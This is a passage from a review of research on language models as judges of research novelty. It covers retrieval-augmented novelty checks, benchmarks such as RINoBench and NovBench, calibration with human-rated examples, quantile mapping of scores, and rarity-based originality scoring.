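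*InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to web pages and code, since an idea may exist as working software before anyone writes a paper about it. It judges the idea using only material from before a stated date and uses later material to suggest improvements. Five simulated reviewers then score novelty, significance and three other qualities. InnoEval hides some of the retrieved material from each reviewer to imitate differences in what people know.

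InnoEval reached an F1 of 74.6 out of 100 when predicting conference decisions in three categories, compared with 58.4 for ScholarEval. Conference decisions depend on much more than novelty, so this is better evidence about judging overall quality than about judging novelty.

*What Is Novel?* (Mostafa, Nguyen and Ahmadi, 2026; later retitled *Are We Truly Innovating?*) combines retrieval with training on reviewers' opinions. The researchers trained a small Llama model on novelty remarks from a collection of about 102,000 reviews. Their system ranks retrieved papers mainly by similarity to the submission, but also favours those that resemble many of the other retrieved papers. When they paraphrased ten papers from 2023, the system identified the original in nine cases and gave all nine a low novelty score. The best of the other models they tested identified four. This shows that the system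 can recognise paraphrased papers, but ten papers are too few to estimate reliably how often it succeeds.

### How much of the improvement comes from retrieval

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. A new system may have a better search, but also a longer prompt, labelled examples, a different model or more steps. If it beats an older system, the retrieved papers may account for much of the improvement or very little.

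Some published results suggest that other parts of the design matter more than retrieval. In Afzal and colleagues' tests, the model's conclusions matched reviewers' 24.7% of the time with a plain prompt. Their redesigned prompt raised this to 71.5%, and the steps for extracting information and building an overview of the field raised it only to 75.3%. They didn't test the retrieved papers as a separate component. When Mostafa and colleagues switched retrieval off, accuracy fell only from 0.62 to 0.60, whereas the same Llama model without their training scored 0.15.

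On ScholarEval's AI ideas, finding more papers and comparing them closely both helped the system cover reviewers' points. Coverage fell from 2.91 to 2.42 when Moussa and colleagues removed the step that finds further papers through recommendations and citations, and to 2.39 when they kept those papers but removed the detailed comparison with each one. To test whether retrieval makes novelty verdicts more accurate, an experiment has to keep the judge, prompt and ideas the same and change only the papers that the judge receives.

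## Tests of whether retrieval improves novelty verdicts

Seeing related papers could make a judge more accurate or more consistent. Advocates of retrieval expect it to improve accuracy. Critics reply that finding the right papers isn't enough, because the judge must also decide how much overlap is too much for an idea to count as new.

Earlier tests support the advocates of retrieval when a single paper is enough to show that an idea isn't new. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, two models detected most disguised papers when they had the original but missed most of them from memory. Most ideas that people want judged overlap partly with several earlier papers, and for these the results are much weaker.

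### Adding five abstracts

Sternlicht and colleagues gave the same six judges the same ideas with and without related work. For each idea, Claude Opus 4.6 listed up to three contributions and wrote five search queries, and the judge received the abstract that best matched each query. The prompt also changed slightly, to ask about originality in relation to the papers provided.

The table gives their verdicts on the 154 pairs of one human and one generated idea, with the counts worked out as before.

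| Judge | No papers: human / tie / generated | Five abstracts per idea: human / tie / generated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 / 54 / 39 | 80 / 49 / 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 / 28 / 29 | 121 / 13 / 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 133 / 5 / 16 | 133 / 6 / 15 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 / 11 / 46 | 97 / 5 / 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 117 / 4 / 33 | 115 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 / 8 / 26 | 112 / 11 / 31 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, almost 16 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 12. The other four judges gained nothing or lost a few pairs. Both judges that improved had often been undecided, and more than half of Opus 4.5's gain came with a fall in ties. When Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the generated ideas with ones from other models, the effects of retrieval were again small and inconsistent, and some were significantly negative.

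The results were similar when judges assessed one idea at a time. On the human-only set, retrieval raised the macro-F1 of Opus 4.5 from 70.7 to 76.4 and that of GPT-5.4 from 66.6 to 72.6. The score of Opus 4.6, the most accurate judge, changed by only 0.3 points on either set.

GPT-5.4 was too strict without retrieval, and its gain may come from becoming more generous rather than from knowing the literature better. Its published scores imply that it accepted 69 of the 154 novel papers and 10 of the 145 less novel ones without retrieved papers, and 87 and 13 with them. Reducing its reasoning effort instead of adding papers produced the same scores, and removing the warnings from its prompt helped even more.

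Many verdicts also changed even though the average effects were small. On the set with generated ideas, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into errors. The published scores imply that it also corrected 25 errors, so 47 of 308 verdicts changed, for a net gain of three correct verdicts. Some of the 47 would probably have changed in a rerun without retrieval.

### How related papers can mislead a judge

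To find out why retrieval sometimes makes verdicts worse, Sternlicht and colleagues read GPT-5.4's reasoning for ten of the 22 new errors. They chose cases in which all three runs were right without the retrieved papers and wrong with them, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In five cases GPT-5.4 rejected a novel paper, and in the other five it accepted a generated idea.

In some rejections, one similar paper outweighed everything else. One submission described how a visual error by one AI agent can spread and grow as other agents build on it. The search found a 2024 paper about a similar snowballing of errors in vision-language models. GPT-5.4 then judged the main concept "strongly anticipated" by earlier work, although reviewers had praised the new setting.

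In other cases, the judge matched each part of an idea to a different paper. One submission combined two existing ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 described both measures as known but called the result "a genuinely new synthesis". When given a paper on each measure, it called the same idea "a direct combination of existing ingredients".

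The opposite error occurred with ChemoSense, a generated proposal to learn representations of taste and smell from their links with images, language, sound and molecular structure. From memory, GPT-5.4 dismissed it as a broad combination of known components. It then received the abstracts of five papers on topics such as predicting smells from molecules and retrieving recipes. None covered the whole proposal, so it judged the proposal novel, as if the five abstracts were the entire literature. Sternlicht and colleagues suspect that the wording of their retrieval prompt encouraged this.

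In the rejected cases, the search found relevant papers, but the judge misjudged how much the overlap mattered. With ChemoSense, the search may also have missed a closer precedent, but the judge had enough knowledge to reject the proposal before it saw any papers. A simple change to the rubric wouldn't fix both kinds of error. Telling the judge to give more credit for combinations might correct the verdict on the probability distributions paper, but it would also make the judge more favorable to ChemoSense.

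These ten cases show how retrieval can cause errors, but not how common each kind of error is. Sternlicht and colleagues selected them because retrieval had made the verdict worse, and they didn't examine the errors it corrected in the same way.

### More thorough searches

Sternlicht and colleagues found that a judge with unlimited web search scored lower than one given only five abstracts, even though five abstracts are a thin sample of a field. The judge with web search was GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer and stronger model than the other six, run at a very high reasoning setting. Its macro-F1 on the set with generated ideas was 78. Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard five abstracts scored 11 points higher at about a tenth of the cost.

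This result makes it unlikely that weak search alone explains the small gains. But Sternlicht and colleagues don't report a score for GPT-5.6 Sol without search, so search may have helped that model even though its final score was lower than Opus 4.6's.

They also tested two dedicated systems, the Idea Novelty Checker and AI Scientist's novelty check, using the same models as the simpler judges. The cheapest simple judge, with low reasoning effort and no retrieval, beat both systems in every comparison, by 8 to 29 points. The scores and total costs with Opus 4.6 on the set with generated ideas were as follows:

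| Judge | Macro-F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, low reasoning effort | 85.4 | $2.59 |
| AI Scientist | 77.2 | $82.05 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 64.2 | $30.66 |

With GPT-5.4, the Idea Novelty Checker accepted too many ideas as novel and AI Scientist accepted too few. If each gave a verdict on all 299 human-written ideas, their published scores imply that the Idea Novelty Checker accepted 257, including 113 of the 145 less novel ones, while AI Scientist accepted only 37. Both systems searched Semantic Scholar with the same cutoff date, so such a large difference probably comes more from how strictly each judges novelty than from which papers it found.

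A different definition of novelty may partly explain why the Idea Novelty Checker calls so many ideas novel. Its labelled examples come from raters who accepted a new combination of facets as novel, whereas Sternlicht and colleagues' labels reflect the standard of a leading conference, which a straightforward combination may not meet. Poor implementation is a less likely explanation, since four of the six researchers in this study also helped build the checker.

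### Ideas that come with the right papers

Another way to separate finding papers from judging overlap is to supply papers known to be relevant. Schopf and Färber did this in RINoBench, their benchmark of 1,381 ideas from ICLR submissions. Each idea comes with an average of 25 titles and abstracts of works the submission cited in its introduction and related-work section.

Schopf and Färber guarded against authors leaving out earlier work that makes their idea look less novel. They had a language model trace each argument in the reviewers' reasoning to the idea itself or to one of the supplied abstracts, and they dropped any idea for which this failed. Unless the tracing went wrong, a judge therefore has the abstracts of the papers the reviewers' arguments relied on, but it still has to decide what score from 1 to 5 they imply.

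The seven models tested did poorly. GPT-5 had the highest macro-F1, at 17.2 out of 100. No model identified any of the 15 test ideas in the lowest category, for ideas with nothing new, and only two small Llama models identified any of the 34 in the highest. The models mostly answered 3 or 4.

Their average error looks better, at 0.93 points for both GPT-5 and o3, but always answering 3 would still beat it. That answer is two points off for ideas at levels 1 and 5 and one point off at levels 2 and 4, so the mean absolute error would be

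(2 × 15 + 60 + 0 + 81 + 2 × 34) / 277 = 239 / 277 ≈ 0.86.

This judge would be right about 87 ideas, or 31.4%. Its F1 would be 48% for level 3 and zero for the other four levels, for a macro-F1 of about 9.6%. GPT-5 has a higher macro-F1 because it correctly identifies some ideas at levels 2 and 4.

Newer models have improved only slightly. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested three GPT-5.6 models, each with and without reasoning, on the same 277 ideas.

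| Judge | Correct | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 31.4% | 9.6 | 0.86 | undefined |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 17.2 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 32.5% | 17.9 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium reasoning | 31.8% | 23.4 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 32.5% | 18.8 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, medium reasoning | 33.6% | 21.1 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
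| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 32.1% | 18.7 | 0.87 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning | 31.8% | 17.3 | 0.89 | 0.21 |

None of the new models has a lower average error than a baseline that always gives the same answer, and the best model gets only six more ideas right. Reasoning raised Luna's macro-F1 by more than five points but also increased its average error. Its exact matches were therefore more even across the categories, but its misses became larger or more frequent.

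Rank correlation rose from 0.14 for GPT-5 to 0.21 for the best GPT-5.6 models, which is still weak. The models do better when they only have to separate the extremes. When Zyskind had six models grade ideas from this collection, they put a highly rated idea above a poorly rated one about two-thirds of the time.

The reference scores are also hard to match exactly. Schopf and Färber averaged several reviewers' scores for technical and empirical novelty and sorted the averages into five bins, so two nearly identical averages can fall into different bins. The submissions date from 2022 and 2023, so hindsight may explain why the models rarely recognise the most innovative ones, but not why they never recognise the ideas with nothing new, since hindsight should make an idea seem less new.

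### Good arguments and wrong scores

The models were much better at explaining their scores than at choosing them. GPT-4.1 compared their explanations with the reviewers' and rated the similarity of GPT-5's line of argument at 0.71 out of 1. GPT-5 also made about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. Fewer than 1% of its claims lacked support in the idea or the supplied papers.

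As with Afzal and colleagues' system, the same facts can support different verdicts. If an idea applies a known method to a new problem with a small modification, one reader could call it a minor variation (2), another could call it a new combination (3), and a judge that counts the modification as a new aspect could justify a 4.

For every ten things that reviewers said were already known, GPT-5 added about twelve that they had not mentioned and that the supplied papers supported. Schopf and Färber suggest that one or two well-chosen arguments are often enough for a person, while models tend to be comprehensive. A long list with points on both sides gives little guidance about which point should decide the score, and may push a judge towards a middling score.

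The figures for how many of the reviewers' points the models recovered are probably too high. The formula divides the number of a model's arguments that match the reviewers' reasoning by the number of arguments the reviewers made, and caps the result at 100%. If reviewers made two points and a model repeated one in two different ways, it would score 100% despite missing the other. A language model also wrote the combined version of the reviewers' reasons after seeing the final score, so some of the similarity may come from the models' writing styles.

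*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests written assessments of novelty rather than scores. It uses 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on natural language processing. A model reads the novelty claims from a paper's introduction, with or without retrieved information, and writes positive, neutral and negative comments. The researchers then compare these with the reviewers' comments.

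Retrieval made the comments clearer for ten of 11 general-purpose models, according to a measure based on keywords, sentence length and fluency. But for nine of the 11, the comments covered fewer of the reviewers' points. GPT-4o's coverage, for example, fell from 23.3% to 22.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved material may distract models from the paper's own contribution.

Their measure of relevance also fell for ten of the 11 models, but this is weaker evidence against retrieval because the measure is based on how closely the comments match the authors' description of their work. Human reviewers scored only 2.79 out of 5 on it, below nearly all of the general-purpose models. A judge that compared the paper with earlier work instead of repeating the authors' claims could also score lower.

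Retrieval brought six of the models closer to the reviewers' balance of praise and criticism and moved five further away. GPT-5's score rose from 0.48 to 0.65, where 1 means the same proportions of positive, neutral and negative comments as the reviewers. The score does not reflect what the comments are about, so a model could praise the wrong contribution and still score 1.

Information Matters' *Can AI Really Understand Scientific Novelty?* (2026), a plain-language account of NovBench, concludes that models are better at expressing novelty than at understanding it. The coverage results support this, but they come almost entirely from accepted papers. The models also saw only claims from the introductions, so a reviewer who had read the whole paper could raise points that no model could have inferred.

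### Lenient ratings and tests without labels

A model given the right papers can still judge novelty too leniently. Kousha and Thelwall describe a 2025 study in which Huang and colleagues gave six models the titles and abstracts of 965 biomedical papers, each with five earlier related papers. One part of the collection compared Nobel Prize papers with other work by the same laureates and with random papers, and the other used citation patterns to separate papers that disrupted a field from those that developed it.

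The models distinguished the levels of originality to some extent but were "overly lenient", which is consistent with the missing lowest scores in RINoBench. The models may have set a low bar for originality, or the five retrieved papers may not have included the closest precedent. The result doesn't show which of these caused the leniency. The models could also have recognised the Nobel Prize papers, which are famous, and ranked them highly without comparing them with other work.

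Liu and Zhai avoid unreliable labels by testing how a paper's novelty score responds to changes in the pool of earlier papers. In one test, removing the works that the paper cites should raise its score.

Researchers tested ten systems, from simple measures of textual similarity to the novelty checks of automated research systems. The systems largely succeeded at detecting repeated ideas that were worded similarly, but had trouble when the resemblance was less obvious. Because the researchers controlled the pool of papers being searched, a missing precedent can't explain these failures. The systems either didn't retrieve the relevant paper or didn't identify its idea as the same.

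Neither kind of system was best at everything, so Liu and Zhai recommend combining measures of textual similarity with language models. But their tests check only whether a score moves in the right direction. A score can do that every time and still be a point too high, so the tests can't show whether a system gives overlap the right weight.

### Whether retrieval makes verdicts more consistent

None of these studies directly measures whether retrieval makes a judge more likely to repeat its verdict on the same idea. The closest evidence is the tie rate of Sternlicht and colleagues' judges. On pairs of two human ideas, retrieval raised the tie rate for five of the six judges and left the sixth unchanged, raising the average from 5.3% to 7.8%. On pairs with a generated idea, the tie rate fell for three judges and rose for three.

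Tie rates are an imperfect measure of consistency. The researchers present each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first idea will tie on every pair, even though it would give the same answer if anyone repeated a request. A judge whose six answers split four to two is inconsistent but doesn't count as tied.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same papers and had them rate 750 generated ideas on RINoBench's five-point scale. Pairs of models agreed fairly closely, with a kappa of 0.61 to 0.72 that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But the models didn't rate the same ideas without the papers, so this doesn't show that retrieval produced the agreement. It also doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, since the models could all tend to give middling ratings.

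### The defenders' replies

These tests used limited searches. Sternlicht and colleagues supplied abstracts, which often leave out the details that distinguish two methods. They also excluded anything published after March 1, 2025, about six months before the submission deadline, so that a submission's own preprint wouldn't give it away, but this also removed genuine precedents from those months. The search agent had the same cutoff and could search only one preprint archive. A full-text search of several databases might do better, but it wouldn't improve the RINoBench results, because the models in that test already had the papers that the reviewers' arguments relied on.

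Errors in the labels are a more serious objection. If a search finds a precedent that the reviewers missed, a judge that correctly rejects the idea will be marked wrong. This could have happened with the submission about errors spreading between AI agents, where the judge found a closely related paper that the reviewers may not have considered. Sternlicht and colleagues count the rejection as a mistake because the reviewers who commented on originality all supported it. Their argument that label errors don't affect instability doesn't answer this objection, because the question is whether the verdict became more accurate.

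The strict selection of papers gives the labels some protection against error. The student who checked a sample of the reviewers' remarks found that only one of 47 concerned something missing from the abstract, so the judges usually had the information the reviewers were discussing. But agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they had searched the literature.

People also disagree when they have the same papers. In Wang and colleagues' study, three PhD students rated 20 ideas. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 when they compared each idea with a fixed set of eight papers, but only 0.14 when they also considered papers from a web search. With agreement that low, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate at only about 0.58 with the students' average rating. The model reached 0.50, which is close to that limit, though the sample was small.

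The defenders' strongest reply is that evidence is useful even when the score is wrong. When GPT-5.4 dismissed the paper on probability distributions, it identified the two earlier papers whose ideas that paper combined. An expert could read them and decide that combining the ideas was harder than the verdict implied. The professor who checked Sternlicht and colleagues' labels similarly cited a well-known 2019 paper as part of the reason for rejecting a generated idea about links between sight and sound.

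This supports using retrieval to prepare a report for a human reader, who can decide how much the overlap matters. This approach works best when the verdict is that a precedent exists, because the reader can open the cited paper and check. A verdict that no precedent exists is harder to verify. For example, the five papers cited in the ChemoSense verdict were real, but reading all of them would have confirmed only that none of those five described the whole proposal.

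## The case for human-rated examples as a scale

A judge that has the right papers to compare against must still decide how much difference from them earns a 3 and how much earns a 4. One argument is that the judge lacks a scale, and that items people have already rated can supply one. Psychologists who study creativity use a similar standard method, the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate products independently without scoring criteria and their combined ratings become the measure.

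A human reference set can fix a scale in three ways:

- The judge reads a few rated items in its prompt before rating a new one.
- The judge rates items without seeing any examples, and a formula then converts its scores into human ones. The formula comes from a set of items that both people and the judge have scored.
- People's own ideas form a pool, and a new idea scores higher if few people in the pool had it. This needs no ratings, only a count.

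### Rated examples in the prompt

*How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity* (Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples help people and models equally. It used answers that science and engineering undergraduates had given to design problems, such as how to increase the use of renewable energy. At least three raters with engineering training had scored each answer's originality from 1 to 5, and their combined scores served as the standard.

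The new raters were 72 people with science or engineering degrees, whom the researchers call experts. Before rating, 37 of them saw three other answers to the same problem, scored 1, 3 and 5, while the other 35 saw no examples. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, then rated the same answers under the same conditions. The table shows how well each group's ratings correlated with the standard.

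| Raters | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| The two models | 0.60 and 0.67 | 0.74 and 0.76 |

The models' improvement was statistically significant, but the people's was not.

A uniform shift in the models' scores wouldn't change a correlation, so the examples must have done more than shift the scores. They may have shown the models what these raters valued. They may also have made scores more comparable across problems, since each problem came with its own examples rated 1, 3 and 5. The human figures are harder to interpret because they pool dozens of people, and differences in how strict those people are lower the correlation even if each person ranks the answers well.

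The examples also made the models worse at distinguishing originality from its facets. Besides originality, every rater scored three facets of it: remoteness (how far the answer is from everyday ideas), uncommonness (how few people would give it) and cleverness. People's ratings of the facets and of originality had correlations between 0.45 and 0.67, so people partly told them apart. The models separated them less well even without examples, and with examples some facets' correlations with originality reached 0.99, so rating those facets separately added almost no information.

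One possible cause is that the examples carried only an originality score, which the models may have extended to everything else. If so, anyone who wants separate scores for novelty and importance should include examples where the two differ, such as a novel but trivial idea. Laverghetta and colleagues did not test this, and they did not vary the examples or their order.

People also blur separate qualities together, a habit known as the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in 12 judge models that scored essays. In a direct comparison on two sets of essays, no model showed a stronger halo than whichever of the two human raters had the stronger one. But the human raters' halo figures changed from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 when calculated by a different method, so figures from different studies aren't comparable.

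### Later tests of rated examples

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the design-problem experiment with current models. Examples also helped in an earlier study by Organisciak and colleagues. *How LLMs See Creativity* (Orwig and Beaty, 2026) reports that in this 2023 study, examples raised GPT-4's correlation with human ratings from 0.53 to 0.66 when the model scored unusual uses for everyday objects.

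A test with newer models found no such gain. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, collected ratings from five people for 200 short Persian literary texts. In pilot runs with several models, adding rated examples generally lowered the correlation with these ratings. The researchers then tested GPT-4.1, which had done best with examples, by giving it examples with high scores, low scores or a mixture. The mixture worked best, but the correlation for originality was 0.34, below the average of 0.40 for seven models without examples.

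Newer models may have less to learn from examples, or examples may help less with literary texts than with design problems. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

The largest test on research articles gave an ambiguous result. In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi put four articles from the same field into the prompt, one for each REF star level. For every run, they chose at random between two articles at each level, so the five runs for an article usually had different examples.

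The examples raised the correlation with Thelwall's own scores in six of ten cases, and with the departmental averages in nine of ten. Ten coin tosses give six or more heads about 38% of the time, so the first result is no evidence of a benefit. They give nine or more heads only about 1% of the time, but the ten cases involve the same articles, so they aren't independent.

Adding the examples did not lower the models' average scores, although every prompt included a one-star and a two-star article. If the models had learned the scale from the examples, they should have started to use its lower end. Instead, scores for the same article varied more from run to run. Thelwall and Mohammadi therefore suspect that the variety of prompts, not learning from the examples, made the averaged scores more informative. Attaching the wrong scores to the same four articles would test this explanation. If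 variety is what matters, the averaged scores should still become more informative.

The models' written reports also suggest that they made limited use of the examples. Gemma 3 27B never seemed to mention them, though its writing style changed. Llama 4 Scout sometimes scored all five articles instead of just the last one. Qwen3 32B did compare articles, but often on unrelated subjects, such as one with implications for forest management, one on hydrogen peroxide and one on flatworms. The design-problem raters, in contrast, saw three answers to the same problem they were judging. Examples may need to be that close to the new item to be of much use.

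### How the choice of examples changes leniency

A small set of examples can also mislead a judge about how common high scores should be. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject the same 200 answers to questions about videos, changing only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Share the judge accepted |
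|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% |

The judge became far more lenient when most of the examples were acceptances, but no stricter when most were rejections. A second set of 200 answers showed the same pattern. However, only one set of examples contained mostly acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types. If judges of novelty behave similarly, a funder that illustrates its scale mainly with successful proposals will get inflated scores.

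Measured accuracy also depended on which examples were drawn. With a single example in the prompt, it ranged from 53% to 71% across five random draws. The model that answered the questions saw the same examples, so not all of that variation came from the judge. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging over several draws.

### Converting the judge's scores into human ones

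A mapping corrects the judge's scores afterwards without changing the prompt. Suppose people have rated ten ideas from 1 to 5, and a judge has scored the same ideas, with each of its scores averaged over several runs.

| Idea | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| People's score | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
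| Judge's score after mapping | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

People scored the ten ideas 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The mapping assigns these same scores in the judge's order, so the idea the judge ranked lowest gets the 1, the next three get 2s, and so on.

Now the judge gives a new idea 3.75. Seven of the ten reference ideas have that score or a lower one, and people gave seven of the ten a 3 or lower, so the new idea becomes a 3. In symbols, the mapping is

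g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

where F_J(j) is the share of reference ideas that the judge scored at j or below, and F_H⁻¹ finds the lowest human score that covers at least that share. Statisticians call this quantile matching.

The mapping corrects the judge's scale. The judge's average drops from 3.57 to 2.9, the same as people's, and its mean absolute error drops from 0.95 to 0.6. The improvement would probably be smaller for new ideas, since these ten determined the mapping. The mapping doesn't correct the order of the ideas. People preferred idea I to idea J, but the judge scored J higher, and J still ranks higher after the mapping.

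The mapping also magnifies drift between runs, because it stretches scores that span 1.1 points over a range of four points. If a rerun moves an idea's score from 3.7 to 3.8, its mapped score jumps from 3 to 4.

The mapping is also valid for only one model and one prompt. Suppose a new version of the judge scores everything half a point lower. The new idea now gets 3.25, which the old mapping converts to a 2, even though its rank among the others hasn't changed. Someone has to score the ten reference ideas again with the new version and rebuild the mapping, but they can reuse the human ratings.

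### How well mappings work in practice

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared quantile matching with other mappings on five collections of chatbot answers, summaries and conversations. Quantile matching reduced the judges' median error by 31%, to 0.53 on a five-point scale. Their median rank correlation with people stayed at 0.494, as the worked example would suggest.

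A mapping needs more than ten rated items. In these tests, stopping after 100 left the error about 9% above the lowest a method ever reached, and stopping after 200 left it about 5 to 6% above. The best method also depends on how many items are rated. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared two methods on a benchmark whose reference scores came from GPT-4, not from people. With 100 reference items, a straight-line correction matched the distribution of those scores better than a more flexible curve did, but with 1,500 the curve did better on every measure.

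No mapping did well on a collection in which each item had its own scoring criteria. A funder that judges each proposal by the standards of that proposal's subfield could have the same problem.

Correcting a model's scores to match human ratings can also make strong candidates harder to tell apart. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 300 expert scores of diagnoses by language models, plus 30 of diagnoses made on the wards, to correct three judge models that were stricter than the experts. It fitted a separate order-preserving curve for each judge and each criterion. The correction removed the average gap between judges and experts and brought the three judges' scores much closer together. But it raised all the scores while the maximum stayed at 5, which squeezed them into a narrower range.

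A mapping made for one kind of item can make scores less accurate when applied to another. Orwig and Beaty had six models rate the creativity of pictures without any examples. For AI-generated images, people's ratings averaged 2.39, and the models' averages ranged from 2.67 to 3.63. For hand-drawn sketches, people's ratings averaged 2.95, and the models' averages ranged from 1.79 to 2.19. A mapping based on the images would lower the sketches' scores, which were already too low.

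A judge can match the human distribution of scores even if it can't tell the items apart. If a judge gave Schopf and Färber's test ideas the right number of each score but assigned them at random, its distribution would be perfect, but its average error would be about 1.2 points, worse than always answering 3. Mapping is therefore most useful when a judge already ranks items well and only its thresholds are off, as may be the case with Lu and colleagues' film plots.

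### Counting how many people had the idea

Originality can be scored by rarity, without asking a model for a rating. Participants list as many uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick, and an idea counts as original if few other participants thought of it. Psychologists had long done this scoring by hand. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) automated it with a system later renamed MuseScorer.

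The difficulty is recognising the same idea in different words, such as "hold papers down" and "use as a paperweight". The system takes one idea at a time, retrieves up to ten groups of similar ideas, and asks a language model whether the new one rephrases any of them. If it doesn't, it starts a new group. The share of participants who contributed to a group then fixes the score of every idea in it:

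| Share of participants with the idea | Points |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 3 |
| More than 1%, up to 3% | 2 |
| More than 3%, up to 10% | 1 |
| More than 10% | 0 |

With 109 participants, an idea earns 3 points if only one person had it and 1 point if four people did. The language model is used only to determine whether two ideas are the same, so it doesn't need a reference point for what a 3 means.

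Bangash and colleagues applied the system to 16,294 ideas from 1,143 people in five datasets. The correlation of 0.89 they report with human scoring comes from one dataset, in which two research assistants had grouped 5,703 ideas from 109 participants by hand. The correlation is between participants' originality scores under the system's groups and under one assistant's groups, not between scores for individual ideas. Each participant contributed about 52 ideas, so mistakes about single ideas largely average out.

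The two assistants each grouped the ideas, and the scores from their groupings correlated at only 0.77. One assistant sorted the ideas into about 400 groups per task and the other into 231, and finer groups make every idea look rarer. Rarity therefore depends on how similar ideas must be to count as the same, much as a novelty verdict depends on how much overlap is allowed.

Rarity also differs from the originality that people perceive. In the other four datasets, participants' rarity scores correlated with human ratings of creativity or originality at 0.42 to 0.77. An idea that is well known in print gets full marks if nobody in the pool has read about it, and so does a nonsensical answer that nobody else gave. The count doesn't measure importance.

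The method also needs many people to answer the same question. In a pool of fewer than 100 answers, even a unique idea makes up more than 1% of them and can't earn 3 points. Research proposals seldom share a question, so almost all of them would be unique and get the same score.

One way round this is to count smaller pieces. *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing* (2026) scores essays by how rare their claims, evidence and counterarguments are in a collection of other essays. Another way is to measure distance. Modarres and colleagues multiplied how unpredictable a text's wording was by its distance from other texts on the same topic. This score correlated at 0.45 with human ratings of originality. On the texts written by people, it did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best overall judge in their tests without examples.

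### Tastes, fields and dates in the ratings

A reference set passes on the standards of the people who made it, and those standards vary. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) lists eight standards for novelty alone, including breakthrough, rarity, repurposing and surprise. An example with a score of 5 and no explanation doesn't show the judge whether the raters were rewarding a rare idea or a clever new use for a common one.

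The Idea Novelty Checker passed many papers whose originality conference reviewers had disputed. A difference in standards may explain this, because the checker's labelled examples came from two raters who accepted new combinations as novel. Reviewers often disagree, so one person's label is a weak reference point. Combining several people's ratings reduces the influence of individual tastes, but it doesn't remove preferences the raters share.

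What counts as novel also differs between fields. Wu and colleagues took all their novelty judgments from a single conference on language processing, where a new dataset can count as a contribution in itself. A model that learned its scale from those judgments might undervalue a historian's reinterpretation of familiar documents.

Ratings also go out of date. A 2023 review in that collection calls a paper's findings less novel because newer models such as ChatGPT contain more knowledge about the physical world than the models the paper studied. The same paper might have received a better rating a year earlier. Used as an example in a prompt, the review would teach a judge what seemed new at one point in 2023.

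Old ratings can distort a mapping in a less obvious way. Suppose a judge marks down older ideas by half a point because it was trained on the work that followed them. If the reference ideas are several years old and people rated them when they were new, the mapping will add the half point back. It will also add half a point to new ideas, which the judge never marked down. To prevent this, the reference ideas must be about as recent as the ones under review, so people have to keep rating new ones.

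## Comparing an item with a reference instead of scoring it

Rated examples and mappings both try to give the judge a better scale, whereas advocates of pairwise comparison prefer to do without one. A judge can pick the more novel of two ideas without a definition of a 4, so its choices should be more consistent than its scores. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) gives the usual argument that each item serves as a reference point for judging the other. Developers of idea-generating systems often follow this reasoning. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), for example, compares research ideas in pairs on novelty, significance and three other qualities.

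Comparing answers directly can reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many answers tied. When asked to compare 3,662 tied pairs in which one answer was better by the study's reference standard, GPT-5 named a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. These answers had nothing to do with novelty. *LigBench* (2026) reports substantial agreement between a model and PhD-level researchers on 100 pairs of research ideas, with the highest agreement on contribution.

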